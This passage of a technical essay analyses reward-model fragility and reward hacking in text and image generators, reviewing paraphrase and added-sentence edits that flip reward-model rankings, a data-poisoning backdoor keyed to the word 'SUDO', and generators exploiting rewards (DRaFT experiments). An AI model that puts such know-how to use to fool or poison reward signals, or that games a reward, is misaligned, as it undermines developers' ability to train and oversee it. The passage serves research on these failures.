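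The clearest example comes from the mathematics items in RewardBench, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. The box predicted the label perfectly in the benchmark, though someone checking the answer has little reason to care about it. However, the label records correctness, so the benchmark doesn't show that boxes predict choices in human preference data. The box is also easy to see, so it counts as a visible shortcut.

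Another edit replaces Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е", and is the closest thing in text to an invisible change of pixels. Ordinary English replies hardly ever contain a Cyrillic "е", so the character cannot have helped to predict choices. A model that fails on such text is fragile, but its failure is not evidence that it relies on a useful feature.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own and a second version that had to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating of reply $y$ and $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, the second version minimised the average of

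$$\big(r(y) - s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(y) - r(\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

| RewardBench category | Standard model, original replies | Standard model, all edits | Standard model, drop from paraphrase | Second version, original replies | Second version, drop from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 90.5% | 1.4 points |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 66.4% | 6.4 points |
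| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 78.9% | 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 84.9% | 5.5 points |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. Random shifts in the scores of close pairs could produce drops of this size, so the drops do not show that the lost wording was useful. The results on the original replies are more suggestive, because accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points when a training penalty made the model ignore differences that a paraphrase can remove. Adversarial training similarly lowered an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs. The reward model's accuracy would fall in this way if the wording it had to ignore helped predict the label. But the language model that wrote the paraphrases may also have changed the substance of some replies, and the penalty would then have trained the reward model to ignore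 real differences. The team checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

### Features found with a sparse autoencoder

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies the 2019 account more directly, by looking for brittle features inside the network. It calls a reward model unstable on a pair if the model ranks the two replies correctly but an edit that leaves the human ranking alone reverses the model's. The paper uses three kinds of edit:

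- **Guided paraphrase.** The gradient of the score difference identifies the five tokens in each reply that influence it most. GPT-4o rewords the reply at those points, and the procedure repeats up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking reverses.
- **Added sentences.** The better reply gets a warning and the worse one an endorsement, as in the example about the Declaration of Independence. The procedure tries five matched pairs of sentences in turn.
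- **A planted trigger.** One reward model had learned from data that an attacker had poisoned, with 10% of examples teaching it to reverse its preference when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt.

The table gives results on Anthropic's harmlessness test pairs. The last two columns count only pairs that the model ranked correctly at first.

| Reward model | Correct before edits | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added sentences |
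|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The trigger reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct rankings. Among the four models, those with lower initial accuracy had more of their rankings reversed, which would be expected if many of the reversed pairs were close to a tie. Reversal rates were often higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but both Skywork models had initially ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly.

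The edits may also affect people's preferences. After one paraphrase, a gentle reply about drinking under stress began "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a reader could reasonably like less. The paper assumes that human raters' ranking stayed the same but reports no check of this.

To look inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In its basic form it computes

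$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

where $h$ is the activation for one token and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, so the list $z$ must allow an accurate reconstruction of $h$ while using few of its entries. The hope is that each entry will then stand for one concept, even if the original layer stores many concepts in superposition. Here $z$ had 16,384 entries, and the team took $h$ from the reward model's twelfth layer.

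For Skywork-Llama, a classifier trained on the differences in $z$ between the two replies distinguished paraphrased pairs from untouched ones with 94.6% accuracy. With the raw activations, it did no better than chance, at 50.9%. But the classifier was separating edited text from unedited text, so it could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording as well as whatever caused the reversals. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead.

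The researchers attributed the reversals to the 200 entries that rose most, on average, between the original and the edited replies. They then reconstructed the activations with those entries set almost to zero and scored the replies again. By construction, the model had initially judged 0% of the reversed pairs and 100% of the unedited pairs correctly. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark covering six skills, including mathematics and safety.

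| Reward model | Edit | Reversed pairs restored | Unedited pairs still correct | RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 87.0%, 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama | Added sentences | 25.2% | 83.9% | 87.0%, 81.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 76.8% | 83.0%, 59.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen | Added sentences | 60.5% | 74.8% | 83.0%, 57.9% |
| Poisoned-Reward | Paraphrase | 35.4% | 84.8% | 41.8%, 41.2% |
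| Poisoned-Reward | Added sentences | 50.4% | 82.5% | 41.8%, 41.6% |
| Poisoned-Reward | Trigger | 95.1% | 95.6% | 41.8%, 41.3% |

In a control on the poisoned model, suppressing 200 random entries restored 14.1% of the pairs reversed by the trigger and 27.0% of those reversed by added sentences, far fewer than suppressing the blamed entries did. For paraphrase, random entries restored 34.8%, almost the same as the 35.4% for the blamed ones. The paraphrasing stops as soon as the ranking reverses, so many of the reversed pairs are probably close to a tie, and almost any disturbance would restore some of them. The experiment therefore identifies entries that respond to an obvious phrase or a planted word, but gives little reason to blame particular entries for the reversals caused by paraphrasing, which are the most relevant to non-robust features.

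The fall on RewardBench 2 may mean that the suppressed entries were useful, but it may also come from poor reconstruction. Skywork-Qwen's accuracy on one set of mathematics items, for example, fell from 73.2% to 37.2% after the entries linked to paraphrase were suppressed, while its accuracy on safety rose slightly. The method replaces $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the autoencoder was trained only on Anthropic's dialogues, so it may reconstruct mathematics badly.

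A second method avoids this problem by leaving the activations unchanged and adding a learned correction to the score. For Skywork-Llama, it restored 81.3% of the pairs reversed by added sentences but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrase. It kept RewardBench 2 accuracy at 86.4%. Since the correction can use every entry of $z$, its success does not show which entries caused the reversals.

The planted trigger comes closest to a controlled test of claim 2. The attacker made a meaningless word predictive of the labels, and the reward model came to depend on it almost completely, so reward models can evidently learn such patterns when the data contain them. However, the trigger is in the prompt, which a generator cannot change, and the attack does not show how often ordinary preference data contain something similar.

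### Image reward models before optimisation

None of these measurements involves an image reward model, so they give only indirect support to claims 1 and 2 for pictures. A direct measurement would record how an untouched reward model responds to small pixel changes, to the removal of fine or coarse detail, and to the identity of the generator. The training data of existing models suggest where such features might arise. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes three of them:

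| Reward model | Base network | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H/14 | About 500,000 from users of a public website |
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 expert rankings |
| Human Preference Score v3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 1 million, on pictures from a wider range of generators |

A reward model trained on images from many different generators learns about more kinds of picture, but if some generators win more often than others, traces of the generator also become more informative about which image is preferred. A researcher could look for reliance on these traces by comparing the model's accuracy on pairs from the same generator with its accuracy on pairs from two different generators. If the model does much better on the mixed pairs, it may be recognising the generator, although the images in those pairs may also differ more in quality.

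To test whether fine detail is predictive, one could subtract a blurred copy of each picture from the original, train a reward model only on what remains, and measure its accuracy on held-out human choices. People do care about some fine detail, such as sharp edges and skin texture, so raters would then have to compare pictures with and without small changes to the fine detail.

### Sorting the results

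The table sorts the main results by the two conditions a non-robust feature must meet. The last column is a judgement based on the definitions, and few of the studies use these terms.

| Feature | Does it predict choices on held-out pairs? | Can it change without changing human judgement? | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed (Tien and colleagues) | Weakly correlated with a synthetic reward | Yes, by construction | Visible shortcut |
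| Signed spoon distance (Tien and colleagues) | Yes, for synthetic preferences | No | Quality wanted up to a point |
| Reply length (Fein and colleagues) | Yes in preference datasets generally, not tested in this study | Not tested with raters | Visible shortcut, or quality wanted up to a point |
| Positive tone (Revel and colleagues) | Not tested on held-out pairs | Not tested with raters | Visible shortcut, or quality wanted up to a point |
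| Boxed answers (Wu and colleagues) | Predicts correctness in a benchmark | Probably | Visible shortcut |
| Wording changed by paraphrase (Wu and colleagues) | Suggested by the accuracy lost on original replies | Checked by hand on a small scale | Non-robust feature or bug |
| Wording changed by guided paraphrase (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | Not tested | Assumed | Non-robust feature or bug |
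| Planted trigger (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | Predicts poisoned labels | Yes, as a meaningless word | Like a non-robust feature, but artificial |

There is good evidence that reward models rely on visible shortcuts. For features that people would overlook, researchers have shown that scores are fragile, but a bug could also explain this. Only retraining of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues used for classifiers would show whether the altered wording carries information about real preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* doesn't include this step, and neither do the papers by Wu, Revel, Tien and their colleagues.

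The paraphrasing procedure could supply pairs for the reward-model retraining test outlined earlier. Paraphrasing reversed Skywork-Llama's ranking of only 586 pairs in the published test set, so the experiment would need many more edits than the study made. It would also need human raters to confirm that the edits did not change which reply they preferred.

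## Why gradient ascent on a reward moves these features most

Claim 3 is that gradient ascent exaggerates the faint patterns a reward model relies on, and moves them further than other properties of the output. The reward model's reliance on these patterns does not by itself imply this. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, algebra shows how it can happen. The effect depends heavily on the generator. With the same reward, a faint feature can supply 99% of the gain in score for one generator and 1% for another.

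### Vulnerability in two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues worked out their account exactly for one artificial task. A coin toss sets the label $y$ to $+1$ or $-1$, and the input $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so the two classes are clouds of the same shape centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. With enough data, a maximum-likelihood classifier learns the true $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and predicts the label as the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

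The adversary's limit applies to the ordinary length of a change $\delta$, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, but the classifier responds to its Mahalanobis length, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, which measures each direction in units of the data's standard deviation. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1, and a full standard deviation where they have one of 0.1. In this task, vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two lengths, and the paper proves three theorems about this mismatch.

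Theorem 1 gives the damage that an adversary can do if it pays a penalty of strength $C$ for the size of its changes. If the data have variances $\sigma_i^2$ along their principal directions, the classifier's loss rises by

$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

For a given total variance, the rise is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C = 10$ and a total of 2 over two directions, it is 0.47 for an equal split and 3.12 for a split of 1.8 and 0.2. The formula does not contain $\mu$, so the theorem covers how brittle a direction is but not how useful it is for telling the classes apart. A low-variance direction counts as vulnerable even if the classes do not differ along it, although a change there makes the input look unusual without altering the predicted label.

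Theorem 2 describes adversarial training, for adversaries that are not too strong. The classifier still learns the true mean, but it replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with a larger one,

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the adversary gets stronger. The smallest variances grow most in proportion, so the classifier gives less weight to the directions in which the data vary least. Theorem 3 concerns the classifier's gradient with respect to the input. In the worst case over $\mu$, adversarial training brings that gradient closer to the line joining the two class centres.

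### The same model for preferences

The 2019 paper does not deal with preferences, but its model carries over if the difference between two outputs takes the place of the image. Let $d$ be the features of output $a$ minus those of output $b$, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the person preferred $a$ and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose that both values of $s$ are equally likely and that, given $s$, the difference $d$ is normal with mean $s\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives

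$$\log\frac{P(s=1 \mid d)}{P(s=-1 \mid d)} = 2\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1} d.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the left-hand side equals the difference between the two scores. The correct reward is therefore a weighted sum of the features with weights

$$w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

If the features are uncorrelated, this reduces to $w_i = 2\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$. When the preferred output leads on a feature by a small but consistent margin, that feature gets a large weight, because the model has to turn a small difference into a confident prediction. More data would only bring the estimate closer to this large weight.

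A feature that predicts nothing alone can still get weight if it is correlated with a predictive feature. Suppose that two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that preferred outputs score higher by an average of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The correct weights are about 5.6 and $-4.4$, because the second feature helps cancel noise in the first. Gradient ascent would push the second feature down almost as fast as it pushed the first up.

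### A worked example

Take two uncorrelated features that predict choices equally well but vary on different scales.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the preferred output | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Choices predicted by this feature alone | 84% | 84% |
| Correct weight | 2 | 20 |
| Movement in a gradient step of length 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same movement in standard deviations | 0.05 | 5.0 |
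| Share of the gain in score | 1% | 99% |

Together the features predict 92% of choices. By the earlier definition for pairs, each feature has a usefulness of 0.71. If people do not mind changes of up to 0.25 in either feature, the robust usefulness is 0.35 for feature 1 and $-2.83$ for feature 2, so feature 2 is useful but non-robust.

The step raises the score by about 10, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new output more than 99.99% of the time. That prediction would be right for two outputs from the original data that differed in this way, but the gradient has changed feature 2 without changing whatever usually goes with it. If feature 2 is the trace of a stronger generator, the step adds the trace without improving the picture. A change of 0.5 is also twice the size that people tolerate, so they may now see the trace and dislike it.

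For features that predict equally well, the share of the gain is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a tenfold smaller deviation means a hundredfold larger share. A small deviation can outweigh weak predictive power. If feature 2 instead has an average lead of 0.001 and a deviation of 0.01, it predicts only 54% of choices on its own, and adding it to feature 1 raises accuracy from 84.1% to 84.3%. Its weight is still 20, and it still supplies 99% of the gain. A developer who compared reward models with and without this feature would see hardly any difference in accuracy.

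According to the algebra, gradient ascent moves a feature more when it varies little, whether or not people care about it. If portraits differ only slightly in eye sharpness, and people reliably choose the sharper ones, gradient ascent will sharpen eyes first, and people may be pleased. Features that vary little are often also ones people don't care about, because the changes people overlook are mostly small, and a small change can reverse a feature only if the feature normally varies little.

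By Theorem 2, adversarial training with $\lambda = 10$ would change the same reward's weights to 1.7 and 1.5. This $\lambda$ corresponds to an adversary that moves the features by about 0.29. The angle between the gradient and $\mu$ would fall from 79° to 35°, consistent with Theorem 3, and feature 2's share of the gain would fall from 99% to 43%. Accuracy would also fall, from 92% to 86%, because the model would rely less on a feature that does predict choices.

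### Whether training reaches the correct weights

Training reaches the weights of 2 and 20 only with enough data and steps. At the start, when both weights are zero, the gradient of the log-likelihood is $\mu/2$, or 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.05 for feature 2, so the weight of feature 1 at first grows ten times as fast. If a developer stopped after one small step, the weights would be in the ratio 10 to 1, and feature 1 would supply 99% of the gain instead of feature 2. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it penalizes the weight of 20 most.

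This is a gap in the case for claim 3. Real reward models are deep networks that rescale features from layer to layer. A pattern that is faint in the pixels may vary a lot by the last layer, and its weight could then grow quickly. The linear model still predicts that later checkpoints of any one reward model should depend more on low-variance features than earlier ones, and this can be tested.

### What the generator can easily change

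The worked example assumes training can move the features directly. Training a real generator changes its parameters instead, which moves its output along $JJ^\top w$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. Suppose each feature has one parameter, and a unit change in feature 1's parameter moves that feature by 1.

| Effect of a unit change in the parameter for feature 2 | Movement of feature 2 relative to feature 1, in standard deviations | Feature 2's share of the gain |
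|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as far | 99% |
| 0.1 | Equally far | 50% |
| 0.01 | A hundredth as far | 1% |

In the middle row, $JJ^\top$ equals $\Sigma$. The output then moves along $\Sigma w = 2\mu$, so both features rise, each in proportion to how much higher it was on average in the data's preferred outputs than in the rejected ones.

A generator trained on ordinary pictures has learned how pictures vary, but whether $JJ^\top$ resembles $\Sigma$ depends on which parameters gradient ascent on the reward adjusts. In the simple generator $x = A\varepsilon + b$, $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers with variance 1, so the outputs have covariance $AA^\top$. If training adjusts $A$ and $b$, then $JJ^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the output moves straight along $w$ regardless of how the generator's outputs normally vary. If training keeps $A$ and $b$ fixed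 and learns a shift $\theta$ of the noise, so that $x = A(\varepsilon + \theta) + b$, then $J = A$ and $JJ^\top = AA^\top$, the covariance of the outputs.

Both kinds of training exist for image generators. DRaFT, a method by Clark and colleagues, adjusts the network by adding small low-rank matrices (LoRA) to its layers. DOODL, an older method they compare it with, optimises the starting noise of each picture, and other researchers have trained a network to adjust the noise. Neither formula holds exactly for a diffusion model, because it has many layers and many denoising steps, but the simple case suggests that adjusting the weights leaves faint features more exposed than adjusting the noise does.

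A generator trained through low-rank matrices can still change fine detail. When Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator filled them with high-frequency patterns. Further training produced strong textures and a loss of content, including an octopus with more than eight arms. Their reward directly favored fine detail, so this shows only that the generator could produce it.

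The optimiser also affects how far each feature moves. Clark and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size. If the features are the parameters, the first step moves both by about the same amount, whatever their weights. Feature 2 still rises ten times as far, measured in standard deviations, and accounts for 91% of the gain.

### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. In its exact form the objective is

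$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution $p$ is from the original $p_{\text{ref}}$. The best $p$ is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the original outputs are normal with covariance $\Sigma$ and the reward is linear, the new outputs have the same covariance and a mean that has moved by

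$$\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta} = \frac{2\mu}{\beta}.$$

These are the proportions of the middle row of the table. With $\beta = 2$, the average output moves by 1 in feature 1 and 0.1 in feature 2, which equals the average lead of preferred outputs over rejected ones. The covariance also doesn't have to equal $\Sigma$. The covariance of all the differences in the data, regardless of which output won, is $\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$, and using it still gives a shift along $\mu$.

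An exact penalty would therefore stop a faint feature from growing faster than the others, but diffusion models have no formula for it. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) uses an upper bound instead, which sums the squared distance between the new and original models' noise predictions over the denoising steps. Clark and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on the last step only. At that step, the penalty for changing the output by $\delta$ is $c\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is measured in the representation the generator uses. The gain $w^\top\delta$ minus this penalty is largest at $\delta = w/(2c)$, which points along the raw gradient. If the features are directions in that representation, feature 2 again supplies 99% of the gain, and the penalty only limits how far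 the output moves.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) states that KL mainly changes how long diffusion training takes, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach comparable rewards. In the linear model, this would happen if the penalty treated all directions alike, or if $JJ^\top$ already resembled $\Sigma$. It would also happen if the generator were exploiting something other than faint features. The paper describes collapse towards recurring styles, colours and visual templates, which sound more like visible shortcuts.

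Another common remedy, LoRA scaling, multiplies the learned low-rank change by a number between 0 and 1 after training. Jena and colleagues show that, if the loss is locally convex around the trained parameters, the scaled model is also the optimum of a problem that penalizes moving the parameters. To first order, scaling shrinks every change in the output by the same factor. Stopping early does the same in the linear model, because the gradient is constant. Both methods reduce the benefit along with the damage and don't change the share that comes from faint features.

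### Where the reward is not linear

Kim and Sim trace reward hacking to sharp regions of the reward and propose to flatten them. A linear reward has no such regions. Its minimum over all changes of length up to $\rho$ is

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} w^\top(x + \delta) = w^\top x - \rho\,\lVert w\rVert,$$

which is lower than the original score by a constant and has the same gradient. Flattening the reward over nearby inputs would therefore leave the worked example untouched.

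Kim and Sim nevertheless report improvements with several generators, measured mostly with proxy rewards and supported by a limited human study. If those improvements are real, flattening must be removing something that the linear model leaves out. It may be removing bugs in sharp regions, since sharpness-aware training removed many bugs from image classifiers while leaving their features as easy to move as before. Flattening might also weaken a non-robust feature if its effect on the score is curved, steep near ordinary pictures and level further away.

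### Whether sampling would avoid the problem

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that pathwise-gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient.

But pathwise and sampling-based gradients both estimate the gradient of the expected reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that both are unbiased under broad conditions. The sampling method can still fail if changing a parameter changes which outputs are possible. For example, if a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, its mean rises by $\tfrac12$ for each unit increase in $\theta$, but the sampling formula gives $-\tfrac12$. Where both methods are valid, neither favours faint features more than the other on average, so any bias towards them comes from the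 reward and the choice of parameters.

The two methods differ in how much noise surrounds that average. In the worked example the pathwise gradient is exactly $(2, 20)$ for every output, with no scatter. For the sampling method, suppose that the generator adds independent normal noise of equal size to both features and that the baseline is the average score. The estimate from one sample then has these properties:

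| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the estimate | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 20.2 | 28.4 |
| Samples needed to bring the noise down to the size of the average | 102 | 2 |

The noise hides feature 1 long before it hides feature 2, so sampling doesn't protect against a single faint feature with a large weight. A faint pattern spread over many pixels is harder to find by sampling. If the generator can adjust every pixel separately, sampling needs roughly as many samples as there are pixel values before the signal matches the total noise, or hundreds of thousands for a typical picture. A pathwise gradient gives the whole pattern at once, so over a training run of realistic length, pathwise training could exploit such patterns much more than sampling does, even though both methods give the same gradient on average.

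The pathwise gradient's advantage shrinks when the reward is jagged. The survey notes that the variance of this gradient has a bound that depends on the reward's steepness, not on the number of dimensions, and shows cases where a sharply peaked function makes the pathwise estimate noisier than the sampling-based one. A reward model full of narrow bugs would therefore make the pathwise gradient noisy, unlike one that depends smoothly on a faint feature.

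Reward hacking also occurs without pathwise gradients. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* finds that generators trained by reinforcement learning exploit a wide range of rewards and produce unrealistic images full of artefacts. Sampling may therefore delay reward hacking or change its form, but it does not prevent it.

### What truncated gradients change

The argument from equal averages assumes that developers compute the full pathwise gradient, and they often do not. A version of Clark and colleagues' method called DRaFT-$K$ sends the gradient back through only the last $K$ of 50 denoising steps. They trained a generator on Human Preference Score v2 with several values of $K$, starting from a score of 0.270:

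| $K$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

The shorter versions took less compute and also did better, but they no longer follow the gradient of the expected reward. If $J_K$ is the Jacobian through the last $K$ steps, a truncated update moves the output along $JJ_K^\top \nabla_x r$ instead of $JJ^\top\nabla_x r$. To first order, the full update can never lower the score, but the truncated one can. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient for $K = 1$ is nearly orthogonal to the gradients for $K$ above 30, so a step with $K = 1$ should hardly change the score if the full gradient is accurate. In practice, $K = 1$ raised the score faster than the full gradient did, probably because the full gradient predicts changes in the score poorly. Gradients grew explosively with $K$, and a gradient that large may describe the reward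 only over steps much smaller than those used in training.

Truncation could favour faint features. Jena and colleagues found that early denoising steps settle a picture's main form and late steps add fine detail, so with $K = 1$ the reward's gradient passes only through the final step, which adds the last of the detail. However, the generator uses the same weights at every step, and Clark and colleagues found that weights learned this way had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps before the picture changed much. The linear model cannot show which effect is larger.

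*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that reward hacking in diffusion models comes from backpropagating the same reward through successive denoising steps as if all of them were equally informative, which encourages repeated structures and over-amplified local patterns. This may make the problem worse, but it cannot be the whole cause, because Clark and colleagues also saw generators lose diversity and realism with $K = 1$, where the gradient passes through only one step.

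### Whether any reward would lead to collapse

Jena and colleagues deny that flaws in the reward are the cause at all. By reward hacking they mean that the generator loses its variety and makes nearly the same picture from any starting noise, and they argue that this follows from maximising expected reward. Their proof lets the generator choose any probability distribution $p$ over pictures. The task is to maximise $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$ subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier $\kappa$ for that condition, the objective becomes

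$$\int p(x)\,\big(r(x) - \kappa\big)\,dx + \kappa.$$

Wherever $r(x)$ is below $\kappa$, the best choice is $p(x) = 0$. If $r(x)$ were above $\kappa$ anywhere, adding probability there would raise the objective without limit. So $\kappa$ must equal the highest reward that any picture gets, and all the probability goes to the picture or pictures that reach it. More simply, an average cannot exceed the maximum, and equals it only if every draw reaches the maximum.

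The proof assumes nothing about where the reward came from or how training proceeds. It also explains why the generator still collapsed when Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this with dropout, which randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in an aesthetic reward model during training. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own maximum.

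The proof does not show which picture the generator will settle on for each prompt. With a perfect reward, it would be the one people like best. The pictures would lack variety, but their scores would have risen along with people's liking for them, so this would not be reward hacking as defined earlier. Jena and colleagues describe the usual result as pictures with little diversity and overly saturated textures, but their proof explains only the lack of diversity. It also describes an optimum that a real generator, with limited parameters and training, may never reach.

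The linear model can explain strange textures but not collapse. It moves every output by the same amount along $w$, which raises the faint feature in all of them but leaves the spread between them unchanged.

A faint feature could also cause collapse by breaking ties. Suppose people like a thousand different pictures equally well for some prompt. A perfect reward would give them all the same score, and the proof would allow any mixture of them. Jena and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reward is not flat at its highest value. Now suppose the reward model adds 20 times feature 2 to the score. If two of the pictures differ by 0.1 in that feature, which is one standard deviation, their scores differ by 2. Under an exact KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, a generator that used to make both equally often would make the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other. With $\beta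 = 0.1$, it would make it about 485 million times as often. This collapse results from a flaw in the reward, and a correct reward would have preserved the variety.

Jena and colleagues' remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, relies on the original model in the early denoising steps and shifts to the fine-tuned one in the later steps. In their user study, it improved both diversity and quality compared with the fine-tuned model alone. The fine detail still came mainly from the fine-tuned model, so at least some of what viewers disliked probably came from the early steps, where faint pixel patterns have little influence. But viewers judged sets of pictures, so the greater variety may have improved their opinion of the quality.

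## What image generators trained through a reward model exploit

In the linear model, a generator that can change every feature freely gets nearly all of its extra score from the faintest predictive feature. Pictures from real generators that have exploited a reward model provide a rough check on this result. The check is rough because researchers have mostly described what looks wrong with the pictures, and the studies below do not measure whether the same property predicted human choices in the preference data.

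### Backpropagating through the sampler

DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, differentiates through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from the pure noise $x_{50}$ to the finished picture $x_0$. At each step the same network estimates the noise in the current version, and a formula removes it and puts back a smaller amount. If step $t$ turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, the chain rule gives

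$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0),$$

where $\partial x_{t-1}/\partial\theta$ counts only the direct effect of the parameters on step $t$. The middle factor is a product of $t-1$ matrices, one for each later step. If each of them stretched a change by 10%, the product for the earliest step would stretch it by $1.1^{49}$, or about 107 times, which is how gradients through a long chain can explode. The truncated version with $K=1$ keeps only the term for $t=1$, where the product is empty.

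Storing every intermediate result for 50 denoising steps would take too much memory, so Clark and colleagues stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest during backpropagation. They trained low-rank additions to the denoising network but did not change the decoder, which turns the network's compressed output into pixels, so the generator could learn only patterns the decoder could already produce. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image twice, denoises each noisy copy in one step and sums the gradients, which reduces their variance.

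The team first trained the generator on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, using an aesthetic predictor trained on people's ratings from 1 to 10 as the reward. The pictures improved for a while, then became very similar. Rewarding differences within each batch restored some variety but could make the pictures overly stylised. With Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) as the reward, the pictures became more colourful and less photographic, and this style spread from animals to subjects outside the training prompts. A generator trained on a mixture of rewards sometimes produced elaborate pictures even for prompts that specified a simple one.

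These failures look like visible shortcuts, or qualities that people want up to a point, because colour and detail are easy to see and people often like them. The team based this interpretation on its own inspection of sample pictures and did not use raters.

In a less prominent experiment, Clark and colleagues used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, as the reward for the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score rose, but after many steps the pictures got worse. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so the features this generator exploited did not come from preference data. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from a CLIP network and may have kept its weaknesses, so a similar loss of quality under either is poor evidence for claim 1, which places the exploited features in the human comparisons.

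### Cat textures and extra strawberries

The cat-like textures mentioned at the start came from using the log-probability that ResNet-50 assigned to the class "cat" as the reward. Generated images of mice, bears and dogs all acquired these textures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on texture, as earlier research had found.

Cat-like texture predicts the label "cat" in photographs, and anyone can see it, so it is closer to a visible shortcut than to an invisible pattern. PGD can change the label a classifier gives a photograph without visibly changing the photograph, but here the gradient passed through a generator and produced a visible change. The pictures may also contain an invisible pattern that contributed to the "cat" label. An adversarially trained classifier could help separate the two, since it would respond much more to the texture than to a faint pattern.

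In another experiment the reward came from OWL-ViT, a network that locates objects named in a text query. When the team rewarded detections of strawberries in pictures of fruit bowls, more strawberries appeared as training went on. When it penalised detections of people at a farmers' market, the people disappeared. Training changed what the pictures showed, even though small pixel changes can presumably fool an object detector as they fool a classifier. This result doesn't fit a strong reading of claim 3, on which training always exploits the faintest feature. The linear model can accommodate it if the generator changes whole objects more easily than faint patterns, since the generator's Jacobian determines how far each feature moves.

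### High-frequency noise

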